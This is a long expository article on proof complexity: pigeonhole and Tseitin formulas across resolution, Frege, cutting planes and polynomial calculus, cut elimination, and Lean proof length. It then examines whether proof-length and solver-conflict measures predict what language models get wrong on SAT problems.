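Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that the pigeonhole formula has a short refutation in resolution if the proof may introduce new variables. Hirsch (2026) teaches a short proof of this kind in *Boolean Satisfiability*, alongside the one in cutting planes.

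Cook's proof turns a supposed arrangement of *n* + 1 pigeons in *n* holes into one of *n* pigeons in *n* − 1 holes. It removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, that pigeon moves to the hole the last pigeon has left empty. The new variable *y*<sub>*ij*</sub>, which is true if pigeon *i* is in hole *j* after the move, is a name for

*x*<sub>*ij*</sub> or (*x*<sub>*in*</sub> and *x*<sub>*n*+1,*j*</sub>).

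From the premises about *x*, the proof derives the same premises about *y*, with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. The number of steps this takes is proportional to *n*<sup>3</sup>. The proof repeats this reduction until two pigeons and one hole remain, which is an immediate contradiction. The total number of steps is proportional to *n*<sup>4</sup>. For seven holes, the proof introduces 42 + 30 + 20 + 12 + 6 + 2 = 112 names.

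A Frege system can't introduce names, so it would have to write these formulas out in full. Each *y* contains three variables from the previous round, so after six rounds a single formula contains 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 of the original variables, counting repeats. With 100 holes, a single formula would contain 3<sup>99</sup>, a 48-digit number.

In 1987 Samuel Buss got around this with Frege proofs of polynomial size. They express the number of true variables in binary, using one formula for each digit. The proof can then show that this number is at most *n* by adding hole by hole, and at least *n* + 1 by adding pigeon by pigeon. The main difficulty is arranging the additions so that the formulas stay small.

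Buss explains in *Proof Complexity I* that a line in a Frege proof is a formula, while a line in an extended Frege proof is in effect a circuit, which can use the result of one part in several places. Many researchers conjecture that Frege systems can't simulate extended Frege systems, but the pigeonhole formula doesn't separate them, since both have short proofs of it.

The strength of a Frege system here depends on how complicated its lines can be. If connectives can be nested only to a fixed depth, regardless of *n*, the pigeonhole formula again needs proofs of exponential size. Miklós Ajtai proved a weaker, superpolynomial bound for these restricted systems in 1988, and others later strengthened it to an exponential one.

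### Tseitin formulas: parity instead of counting

Cutting planes has an advantage on the pigeonhole formula because that formula is about quantity. A different system has the advantage on the Tseitin formulas from the previous section, which are about parity. They specify whether each node of a connected graph has an odd or even number of its edges switched on, and they require an odd number of nodes to be odd.

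In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the condition for a node with edges *x*, *y* and *z* is an equation such as *x* + *y* + *z* = 1. Adding the equations for all the nodes gives the contradiction 0 = 1, because every edge appears twice on the left and cancels, while the right sides add up to an odd number. A graph with 40 nodes takes 39 additions, whatever its shape.

Resolution has no parity equations, so a resolution proof must express them as clauses. An equation with *b* variables takes 2<sup>*b*−1</sup> clauses, each of width *b*. When a proof combines the equations for a group of nodes, the edges inside the group cancel, leaving only the edges that connect the group to the rest of the graph. The length of a resolution proof therefore depends heavily on the number of these edges.

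Resolution can refute Tseitin formulas on a ladder, a graph with two rails joined by rungs, in polynomially many steps. The proof can go from one end of the ladder to the other, and only two edges connect the finished part to the rest at any point. In an expander graph, every group of up to half the nodes has many edges leading out of it, roughly in proportion to its size. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that Tseitin formulas on expanders need exponentially long resolution refutations. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) gives the bound as 2<sup>Ω(*n*)</sup> for expanders with *n* nodes in which every node has the same fixed number of edges.

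Verma also ran Glucose on both kinds of graph. For the expanders, Verma used random graphs with three edges at each node. Such graphs are very likely to be expanders, but Verma did not check each one.

| Nodes | Additions modulo 2 | Median conflicts, expander | Median conflicts, ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 28.5 | 8 |
| 12 | 11 | 68.5 | 20 |
| 16 | 15 | 113 | 33 |
| 24 | 23 | 550 | 59 |
| 32 | 31 | 2,551 | 84 |
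| 40 | 39 | 5,550 | 117 |

The two kinds of formula require the same number of additions modulo 2 at every size, but the expander with 40 nodes produces 47 times as many conflicts as the ladder. Expanders produced more conflicts on all six solvers, with a mean at the largest size between 32 and 227 times as high as for ladders.

Parity is harder to express in cutting planes, and an old conjecture held that Tseitin formulas are hard to refute there, but there was little evidence for it. *Stabbing Planes* (2017) pointed out that the only known way to prove lower bounds for cutting planes is to reduce the question to a problem about a restricted type of circuit, and that this problem is easy for Tseitin formulas. It also gave quasi-polynomial refutations of these formulas in a related system, stabbing planes, which can split a proof into cases such as "this sum is at most 5" and "this sum is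 at least 6".

The refutation divides the nodes into two halves and splits into cases by how many of the edges between them are on. In each case, the parity is wrong for exactly one half, because the total over all the nodes is odd. The proof then splits that half in the same way, and repeats this until a single node is left. There are about log *n* rounds with polynomially many cases in each, so the size is *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup> for graphs with few edges at each node.

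Daniel Dadush and Samarth Tiwari obtained their short cutting planes refutations by translating these stabbing planes refutations. According to *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut* (2021), the translation increases the depth of the proof from at most proportional to log<sup>2</sup> *n* to quasi-polynomial. A difficulty ranking based on the best cutting planes proofs known in 2019 would have ranked these formulas far too high.

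### Systems that rank the formulas in opposite order

The pigeonhole formula's difficulty differs between cutting planes and resolution. Changing the rules can also change which problems are harder than others, so a forecaster can't assume that a difficulty ranking from one proof system will hold in another.

Polynomial calculus is a proof system whose lines are polynomial equations. Its rules allow adding two equations and multiplying an equation by a variable, and a refutation ends in 1 = 0. One measure of difficulty is the degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. Degree plays a similar role to width in resolution.

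In arithmetic modulo 2, polynomial calculus can refute a Tseitin formula by adding the equations for the nodes. The degree never has to exceed the number of edges at a node, which is three in Verma's graphs. For the pigeonhole formula with *n* holes, Alexander Razborov proved in 1998 that the degree must be at least *n*/2 + 1, even in other kinds of arithmetic. With 100 holes, some line must therefore contain a product of at least 51 variables. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, 2026) builds on Razborov's result.

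The Tseitin formulas are easier than the pigeonhole formula in polynomial calculus modulo 2. In cutting planes, the pigeonhole formula has the shorter known proofs, which are polynomial in length, while the shortest known proofs of Tseitin formulas on expanders are quasi-polynomial. Nobody has proved that the Tseitin formulas lack polynomial-length proofs in cutting planes.

Tseitin formulas can provably require deeper cutting planes proofs than the pigeonhole principle. De Rezende and colleagues cite results that Tseitin formulas can require depth proportional to the number of variables, while the pigeonhole proof above needs depth not much greater than the square root of the number of variables.

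The rules of inference also matter at small sizes. The pigeonhole formula for seven holes has 56 variables, and the Tseitin formulas on 40-node expanders have 60. They were about equally hard for Glucose, which needed 7,100 conflicts for the pigeonhole formula and a median of 5,550 for the Tseitin formulas. But the pigeonhole formula has a cutting planes refutation with 42 divisions, and the Tseitin formulas have a refutation with 39 additions modulo 2. The rules therefore determine whether a benchmark made of these two problems contains a hard one and an easy one, and which one is hard.

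Resolution over parities combines parity equations with case analysis. It works like resolution, but each line joins parity equations with "or". Braun proved in September 2026, with substantial help from AI models and a proof checked in Lean, that this system still needs exponentially long refutations for the bit pigeonhole principle, where each pigeon has a few variables that give the number of its hole in binary. With nine pigeons and eight holes, that takes 27 variables, compared with 72 in the ordinary encoding. The theorem does not cover the ordinary encoding.

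Braun's theorem applies only when there are at least 2<sup>32</sup> holes (about 4.3 billion). At that size, it guarantees that a proof has more than 10<sup>55</sup> lines.

### Where the choice of rules matters less

The first section showed why Frege systems with the same connectives simulate one another. Different connectives cause an extra problem, but Robert Reckhow proved in 1975 that systems with different connectives also simulate one another.

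Suppose one system has "exactly one of A and B" as a connective and another has only "and", "or" and "not". In the second, the same statement is "(A and not B) or (not A and B)", which contains A and B twice. If these connectives are nested 100 deep, a direct translation can double the formula's size 100 times. Reckhow avoided this by first rearranging each formula of size *s* so that its nesting is only about log *s* deep. Doubling log *s* times multiplies the size by only *s*, so the growth stays polynomial.

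A count of Frege steps therefore depends little on which textbook's rules are used, as long as the lines are unrestricted. A limit on nesting makes this less certain, because translating between sets of rules can add a fixed amount of nesting (Conneryd 2026, *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*). Conneryd studied Frege systems that can count modulo a prime number but allow only two levels of nesting, and had to extend an earlier theorem so that the result would hold for every set of rules.

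That result, proved mainly by ChatGPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT-6.1 Sol, shows that certain random formulas need refutations of superpolynomial size in these systems. The proof uses a theorem from *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (2026) that turns a high enough lower bound on polynomial calculus degree into a lower bound on proof size. With three or more levels of nesting, the theorem needs an even higher degree bound, and Conneryd showed that refuting the same random formulas does not require a degree that high.

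Nobody has yet proved that any family of tautologies needs superpolynomially long proofs in Frege systems with no limit on nesting, the ordinary logic of textbooks. The best known lower bound on the size of Frege proofs is only quadratic, and on 5 December 2026, Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) still listed superpolynomial lower bounds for Frege and extended Frege systems as open. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) argues that progress will require methods that don't depend on simple combinatorial principles being hard to refute, because strong systems refute pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas efficiently.

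## How lemmas, definitions and automation shorten proofs in mathematics

Cook's short proof of the pigeonhole principle works by introducing new names. Mathematicians routinely do something similar when they define a term, prove a lemma about it, and use both without repeating the details. AI systems that write formal proofs use the same lemmas and definitions, along with programs that fill in routine steps. All of these change how many steps it takes to prove a theorem.

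### Lemmas and the cut rule

A lemma is a statement proved once for use elsewhere. The corresponding rule of inference, called *cut*, combines a proof of A with a proof of B from A to give a proof of B. The lemma A doesn't have to appear in B.

First-order logic extends propositional logic with "for all" and "there is", which refer to individual objects such as numbers. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that any first-order proof that uses the cut rule can be turned into one that doesn't. His procedure, called cut elimination, produces a proof that contains only pieces of the statement it proves, with various terms filled in for the variables, but the new proof can be much longer.

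Suppose that 0 has some property P, and that whenever a number *x* has P, so does *x* + 1. Without lemmas, a proof that 1,024 has P must apply this rule 1,024 times. A shorter proof first applies the rule twice to show that whenever *x* has P, so does *x* + 2. Applying that lemma twice proves a similar lemma for *x* + 4, and so on up to *x* + 1,024. The ten lemmas take two applications each, and applying the last one to 0 completes the proof, for a total of 21.

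Here one general rule supplies every link in the chain of implications, so a lemma proved once works anywhere in the chain. In the earlier section's chain, each link was a separate premise, so regrouping them did not shorten the proof. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) describes an algorithm that finds lemmas. For one family of statements, the shortest cut-free proofs have more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and the algorithm turns them into proofs whose length grows in proportion to *n*.

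The gap can be much wider than exponential. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov found statements whose cut-free proofs grow faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials. In the version given in *Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality* (2014), some theorems have proofs of length *n* with cuts but need length 2<sub>*n*</sub> without them, where 2<sub>0</sub> = 1 and each later number is 2 to the power of the one before. The sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next number has 19,729 digits.

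In the formula from Orevkov (1979), *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, P(*x*, *y*, *z*) can be read as *x* + 2<sup>*y*</sup> = *z*. The premises are then that every number has a successor and that adding 2<sup>*y*</sup> twice is the same as adding 2<sup>*y*+1</sup>. The conclusion is that 2<sup>0</sup> exists, that 2 to the power of that number exists, and so on for *k* rounds. A proof with cuts can use lemmas about whole classes of numbers, such as those *y* for which 2<sup>*y*</sup> can be added to any number, and its length is proportional to *k*. A cut-free proof has to work up through the numbers themselves. For *k* = 6, Orevkov gives a 253-line proof with cuts and shows that any refutation in first-order resolution has at least 10<sup>19,200</sup> clauses.

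Removing cuts lengthens proofs less in propositional logic. According to *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, the increase can still be exponential, as it is for the pigeonhole principle.

### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos published a more readable example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It has five premises about a function *f* and a property D:

1. *f*(*n*, 1) = 2 for every *n*.
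2. *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2 for every *x*.
3. *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*)) for every *n* and *x*.
4. 1 has the property D.
5. Whenever *x* has D, so does *x* + 1.

The conclusion is that *f*(5, 5) has D.

This is obviously true if *f*(5, 5) is a whole number, because premises 4 and 5 eventually reach every whole number. The trouble is the size of *f*(5, 5). The premises make *f*(1, *x*) equal to 2*x*, *f*(2, *x*) equal to 2<sup>*x*</sup>, and *f*(3, *x*) equal to a tower of *x* twos, so *f*(3, 4) is 65,536. *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and *f*(5, 5) is far larger.

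A proof that applies premise 5 one number at a time would therefore be too long to fit in the universe. Lemmas within first-order logic don't shorten it enough. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) reports Boolos's estimate that any derivation of the conclusion in a standard first-order system has at least *f*(4, 4) symbols.

Second-order logic can also make statements about all properties or sets of objects, and there the proof fills less than a page. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and, along with any *x*, also contains *x* + 1. Call a number *reachable* if it belongs to every inductive set. Finally, call *n* *good* if the set of all *y* for which *f*(*n*, *y*) is reachable is inductive. The proof then goes like this:

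1. The number 1 is good. *f*(1, 1) is 2, which is reachable, and if *f*(1, *y*) is reachable, so is *f*(1, *y*) + 2, which is *f*(1, *y* + 1).
2. If *n* is good, so is *n* + 1. Again *f*(*n* + 1, 1) is 2. Now suppose that *f*(*n* + 1, *y*) is reachable. It then belongs to every inductive set, including the set of all *z* for which *f*(*n*, *z*) is reachable. So *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *y*)) is reachable, and by premise 3 this is *f*(*n* + 1, *y* + 1).
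3. Using step 2 four times shows that 5 is good. Since 5 is itself reachable, so is *f*(5, 5).
4. By premises 4 and 5, the numbers with property D form an inductive set. So *f*(5, 5) has D.

The proof never calculates *f*(5, 5). It is short mainly because of its definitions, as an experiment with automated provers shows. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to provers for higher-order logic, which can also reason about properties. None could solve it unaided. The experimenters then supplied two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for "*f*(*x*, *y*) is reachable". With these, three provers found short proofs and generated the necessary lemmas themselves. The fastest, E, took 13.8 seconds. When the experimenters combined the two definitions into one, E took 0.3 seconds.

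Given the two definitions, the three provers found proofs of 29, 45 and 445 inferences. Benzmüller and colleagues warn that comparing these numbers is not meaningful, since each prover has its own rules. They attribute the provers' failures without the definitions to a focus on cut-free search, which excludes some short proofs. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) makes a similar point about first-order provers, whose usual methods, including resolution, only work with material from the problem.

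### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936, Kurt Gödel announced a general theorem about such gaps between systems of arithmetic of increasing order. First-order arithmetic refers only to numbers, second-order arithmetic also to sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic also to sets of those sets, and so on. For any order *n* and any function *g* that a computer can calculate, there are infinitely many statements, provable at both order *n* and order *n* + 1, whose shortest proof at order *n* is longer than *g*(*l*), where *l* is the length of their shortest proof at order *n* + 1.

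So no computable formula can give, for every theorem, an upper limit on the proof's length in the weaker system based on its length in the stronger one.

The usual example is a sentence that refers to itself: "This statement cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic in fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros.

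Consider the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." If it had a proof that short, Peano arithmetic could also prove by a finite check that the proof exists, and so refute the statement. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof, and the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but that takes more than a googolplex symbols. If we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", the argument in this paragraph becomes a short proof.

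### What counts as a step in Lean

Most AI systems that write formal mathematics use Lean, a proof assistant that checks every inference. Its main library, mathlib, supplies definitions and lemmas that mathematicians have already formalized. A person or AI system writing a Lean proof usually writes a list of *tactics*, commands that simplify, split or settle the current goal. A natural way to count a proof's steps is to count its tactic calls.

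Here is a Lean proof that adding three whole numbers in reverse order gives the same sum:

```lean
example (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm a b]
  rw [Nat.add_comm (b + a) c]
  rw [← Nat.add_assoc]
```

The first line after the statement swaps *a* and *b*, the next moves *c* to the front, and the last shifts the parentheses. The tactic `omega`, which handles equations and inequalities of this simple kind, does the same job in one call:

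```lean
example (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  omega
```

With ten numbers instead of three, the method in the first proof takes 45 calls, while `omega` still takes one.

LeanAgent, a theorem-proving system from 2024, ordered its training material by *e*<sup>*S*</sup>, where *S* is the number of steps in a theorem's existing proof. On that scale, the 45-call proof is about 10<sup>19</sup> times as hard as the one-call proof of the same statement. The order of the theorems depends only on the step count, since the exponential preserves it, and the step count depends on which tactics the human author happened to use.

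Automation shortens the proof an author writes, but it doesn't shorten the proof Lean checks and can even lengthen it. A tactic such as `omega` generates a detailed proof for Lean to check, called a proof term, which can be longer than the one a person would have built by hand.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared the proof terms in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics with those in mathlib. OpenAI's proofs were longer, mostly because they called more automation. Aryal also estimated how much length each proof could save by proving every repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs had achieved 31% of that possible saving, and mathlib's had achieved 73%. Among proofs that called no automation, the figures were 55% and 86%.

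Stating a lemma doesn't always shorten a proof. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of mathlib's, the intermediate claims made the proof larger.

### How far machine-written proofs can shrink

Training a prover only to produce correct proofs does not reward short ones. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

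In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten such proofs. The model generates many shorter versions of a proof, Lean rejects the incorrect ones, and the next round starts from the shortest correct version. They measured length in Lean tokens, the basic symbols and words of the code. They tested the model on Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs for two sets of competition problems, miniF2F and the harder PutnamBench, and on Seed-Prover's proofs of four IMO problems.

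| Proofs | Tokens before | Tokens after | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (average of 194) | 334 | 75 | 4.5 |
| PutnamBench (average of 75) | 1,468 | 811 | 1.8 |
| IMO 2025, problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 1.8 |
| IMO 2025, problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 2.1 |
| IMO 2025, problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 2.0 |
| IMO 2025, problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 2.2 |

Gu and colleagues report that proofs shrank by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench, with every proof weighted equally. Average proof length fell by less, 78% and 45%, because longer proofs affect that average more and shrank by a smaller percentage. One Putnam proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76.

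Most of the shortened proofs also took Lean less time to check, but some took much longer. This usually happened when the model had replaced an efficient argument with a single tactic that tries every case. The proof then has fewer steps because each step does more computation.

The shortened lengths are still only upper bounds on the minimum length. Proofs from miniF2F and PutnamBench kept getting shorter when the experimenters raised the number of candidates per round from 64 to 1,024, so more searching would probably shorten them further.

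### Learning a library of lemmas

ProofOptimizer rewrites one proof at a time, whereas *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for lemmas that will help with many theorems. It repeats two stages. It first tries to prove a set of training theorems, breaking hard ones into smaller claims. It then groups similar claims, uses a language model to propose general lemmas that would cover each group, and keeps those it can prove. It also drops lemmas it rarely uses, which keeps the library below 100 lemmas.

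Using GPT-5.3-Codex, DreamProver solved 104 of 154 inequality problems. The same model and procedure solved 55 without DreamProver's lemma library. The system used 35 of its 41 inequality lemmas on the test problems, and these lemmas appeared in 71 of the 104 proofs. Across inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, DreamProver's proofs were on average half as long as those of Hilbert, a comparable system that breaks problems down but doesn't keep lemmas from one problem to the next.

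A library can grow so large that useful lemmas are hard to find. This happened in a version that neither grouped similar claims nor refined the library over several rounds. That version solved 53 problems, slightly fewer than the one with no library.

Average proof length can also be a misleading sign of progress. DreamProver's proofs were longer on average than those of language models working alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to DreamProver solving harder problems, which needed longer proofs.

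### Different models, different lengths

Different models write correct proofs of different lengths for the same problem, even without a new library or a shortening tool. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) introduced ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems that compares proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. A strong model cut as many words as possible from each correct proof without changing the argument. The ratio between the original and shortened word counts shows how much of the text was unnecessary.

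Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they had to be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, and they were nearly always more concise than Gemini 3.1 Pro's on problems that both had solved. Conciseness was only weakly related to accuracy. Models wrote more concisely when told to, but the stricter of two such instructions lowered the median model's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, because models left out essential steps or asserted them without proof.

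This test measures padding, since the shortened version keeps the original argument. It would give the same score to a ten-step proof and a hundred-step proof if neither contained any padding. The models' arguments also often differ from human ones. About a quarter of their correct solutions used a technique that didn't appear in the human solutions Petrov and colleagues had collected. In number theory, many of these relied on obscure results from the literature, which take one line to cite however long their proofs are.

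ProofGrid removes most of this freedom. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write many of their proofs in a small formal language for natural deduction, a style of logic in which a proof can make temporary assumptions and discharge them later. The whole language fits in a short prompt, and a program checks each inference. Because the models share one set of rules and can't use a library, the number of steps in their proofs can be compared across models.

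The smaller steps also separate the models more clearly. On MATH 500, a benchmark that grades final answers, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49%. Part of the contrast arises because MATH 500 scores are already near the maximum. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often planned a proof well overall but made mistakes in carrying it out. A format that accepts larger steps would hide some of those mistakes.

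### How a growing library changes measured difficulty

Suppose the proof of a theorem takes 300 tactic calls, 200 of which establish an intermediate result. Once that result is added to mathlib, a new proof can cite it and needs only 101 calls. A model that can manage only about 100 calls can now prove the theorem, even though the theorem hasn't changed.

The effect on a measured trend depends on whether the benchmark's difficulty labels are updated. If the benchmark still lists the theorem as a 300-step problem, the model appears to have tripled the length it can handle. If someone remeasures the theorem with the new library, it becomes a 101-step problem and the model appears not to have improved. A new tactic has the same effect. To separate better reasoning from better tools, researchers have to test old and new models with the same library version and tactics. Aryal took a similar precaution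 by compiling all the compared projects against one version of mathlib.

Forecasters could answer that these differences in proof length hardly matter in practice. Logicians constructed the statements that have astronomical gaps to show that such gaps exist, and the gaps are much smaller for ordinary problems. The measurements mostly support this. ProofOptimizer shortened proofs by an average factor of 1.8 to 4.5, and DreamProver's proofs were half as long as Hilbert's. A doubling time would also stay the same if proofs were shorter by the same factor for every problem and every year.

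But even a modest reduction in proof length can matter a lot if it happens during the period a trend covers. Suppose the labeled length of the proofs models can handle doubles every year, growing 16-fold in four years. If better tools made the actual proofs 4.5 times shorter over that time, the number of steps models carry out themselves would have grown only about 3.6-fold, doubling about every 26 months instead of every 12.

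ProofOptimizer also shortened proofs unevenly. The average PutnamBench proof was 4.4 times as long as the average miniF2F proof before optimization and 10.8 times as long afterwards. The ratio may have grown partly because the optimizer had more trouble with long proofs. A forecaster who used proof length to judge how much harder PutnamBench is than miniF2F would get very different answers from the original and shortened proofs.

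We also can't learn much from these experiments about how much the existing library contributes, because ProofOptimizer and DreamProver both had access to mathlib. They measured how much further proofs could be shortened after mathematicians had supplied many definitions and lemmas. Boolos's problem shows how much a single definition can help. E found a proof in under a second when given the definition, but none of the provers found one without it.

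## Testing whether a hardness measure predicts what language models get wrong

Suppose a forecaster has fixed the rules, the library and the tools, and can rank problems by proof length or conflict count. The ranking helps forecast what language models will get wrong only if models fail more often on the problems it ranks as harder. Logicians and solver designers developed these measures for proofs and search programs, so the forecaster has to check whether they also work for language models.

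Even among SAT solvers, a formula that is hard for one may be easy for another. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) describes a search for formulas that a group of three solvers would take a long time to solve. One of the two hardest formulas took the group 12 seconds, but a fourth solver, march, solved the two in 0.63 and 0.42 seconds. A separate search against four solvers, including march, found formulas that were hard for march too.

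### Why failure near the threshold is hard to interpret

Many tests of language models on SAT problems use random formulas. A typical generator picks three variables for each clause and negates each one with probability one half. A formula's clause density is its number of clauses divided by its number of variables. Large formulas with a density below about 4.27 are almost always satisfiable, meaning some assignment of values makes them true, while those with a higher density are almost always unsatisfiable.

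Solvers work hardest near the threshold. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports how many conflicts Glucose had on 8,000 random formulas. With 100 variables, the typical count near the threshold was about 30 times as high as at densities of 3 and 3.5. With 200 variables, it was more than 400 times as high.

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five models on random formulas with up to 10 variables. They presented some as plain formulas and others as puzzles about which dishes to order for a group with different tastes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the threshold but answered only about 10% correctly near it. DeepSeek R1 did better near the threshold than the other four did on easy formulas. Hazra and colleagues concluded that a problem's inherent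 hardness explains these failures better than its size or depth alone.

Up to the threshold, solver effort rises with density, but each extra clause also makes the formula longer and its solutions rarer, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of these changes. A random assignment satisfies a clause of three variables with probability 7/8, so it satisfies *m* random clauses with probability (7/8)<sup>*m*</sup>. With 10 variables there are 1,024 assignments. On average, about 269 of them satisfy a formula of density 1, 19 satisfy one of density 3, and three satisfy one of density 4.3. A model that guessed an assignment without searching would therefore do worse as density approached the threshold.

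The models other than R1 did better on formulas with more solutions, both near the threshold and away from it. R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. Well above the threshold, a model can score well again by answering "no solution" whenever a formula has many clauses.

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with logic grid puzzles, whose clues determine details such as who lives in which house and what each person drinks. Most models struggled once the solver Z3 averaged more than 20 conflicts on a puzzle. But puzzles with more conflicts also tended to be bigger. A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* attributes has (*N*!)<sup>*M*</sup> possible arrangements, which is four for the smallest grids and more than 10<sup>17</sup> for the largest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of all the puzzles but only 1% of those with at least 10<sup>10</sup> arrangements.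 Separating the effect of conflicts from that of size would require comparing puzzles with the same grid size, which the benchmark allows because it has 40 puzzles for each size.

Size alone can predict average scores fairly well. *SATURN*, a method for training models on SAT problems, ranks formulas by the following estimate:

*D* = log<sub>2</sub> *k* + 2 log<sub>2</sub> *l* − *n* + *k*/*n*

Here *k* is the number of variables, *l* is the number of clauses and *n* is the number of variables in each clause. Doubling the number of clauses always adds 2 to *D*, so the estimate has no peak at the threshold. In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the estimate on satisfiable formulas. A linear function of *D* explained 71% of the variation in one model's average scores and 72% in another's. Each average covers a group of formulas with the same *D*, so these results don't show how well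 *D* predicts success on a single formula.

Proof depth may also be a useful predictor. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues note in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) that the required depth of inference often predicts difficulty well in tests on planning, puzzles and graph search. But deeper problems are usually longer too, which raises the same question about size.

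### Models that prefer one answer

Accuracy can also collapse near the threshold because a model keeps giving the same answer. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave models random formulas with 75 variables. At a density of 3.5, most models got nearly all of them right. At densities of 5 and above, where the solver's work had fallen again, most got nearly all of them wrong.

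A model that always answered "satisfiable" would produce the same curve, because almost all the low-density formulas are satisfiable and almost none of the high-density ones are. GPT-5 and o1 were the main exceptions, with much higher accuracy at high density.

To avoid this bias, Zhang and colleagues made small edits to unsatisfiable formulas, such as flipping a negation or deleting a clause, until they had a satisfiable version of each. The two formulas in a pair have almost the same density, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" and flipping a coin both give 50% accuracy, but the first gets no pairs right and the second gets 25%.

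With 25 variables, models without reasoning training typically got fewer than 20% of the pairs right, although they got around 50% of individual formulas right. GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right. With 50 variables it got 35% right, but only about a fifth of its runs finished within the time limit. GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables on formulas with two variables per clause, which fast general algorithms can solve.

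*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that Llama3-70B had a strong bias toward answering "satisfiable" on the hardest formulas tested. The model got 53% of the satisfiable formulas right but only 16% of the unsatisfiable ones, and it labeled 80% of the unsatisfiable ones satisfiable.

Matched pairs show whether a model can tell satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas apart, but not whether longer proofs cause more errors, because the satisfiable formula in each pair has no refutation. Testing the effect of proof length requires unsatisfiable formulas of about the same size and density, some with short refutations and some with long ones.

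### Tseitin formulas with the same density

Tseitin formulas are well suited to this test because the shape of the graph can change the length of a resolution proof without changing the number of clauses. *Beyond Clause Count* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) tested models on several families of Tseitin formulas with matched numbers of clauses, and some families were still much harder for the models than others. Overall accuracy also often hid a strong bias toward one verdict. But Verma points out that these families differed in number of variables, input length and clause width, any of which might explain the results.

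Verma's own experiment controlled for more of these differences. It compared the expander and ladder formulas from the section on the pigeonhole principle. The two kinds have nearly the same number of variables, at most three variables per clause and a density of about 2.67. Resolution needs exponentially long proofs for expanders but not for ladders. With about 60 variables, Glucose averaged 51 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. If proof length determines what models get wrong, models should do better on ladders.

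Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each received the same 243 formulas, 60 from each of four families plus three pigeonhole formulas. The models had to answer only whether each formula was satisfiable.

| Formulas | Satisfiable? | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density about 3 | Yes | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Tseitin on expanders | No | 18% | 53% | 30% |
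| Tseitin on ladders | No | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, density about 6 | No | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole (three formulas) | No | 100% | 33% | 100% |

Llama 3.3 did 20 percentage points better on ladders than on expanders, and Mistral did 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. The average difference was 1.7 points in favor of ladders, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.74). Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, models were slightly more likely to be right on formulas where Glucose hit more conflicts (a correlation of +0.15).

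The graph made a difference even though the average is small. Llama 4's 32-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). But the direction depends on the model, so a forecaster can't use a single ranking of the two families for all three models.

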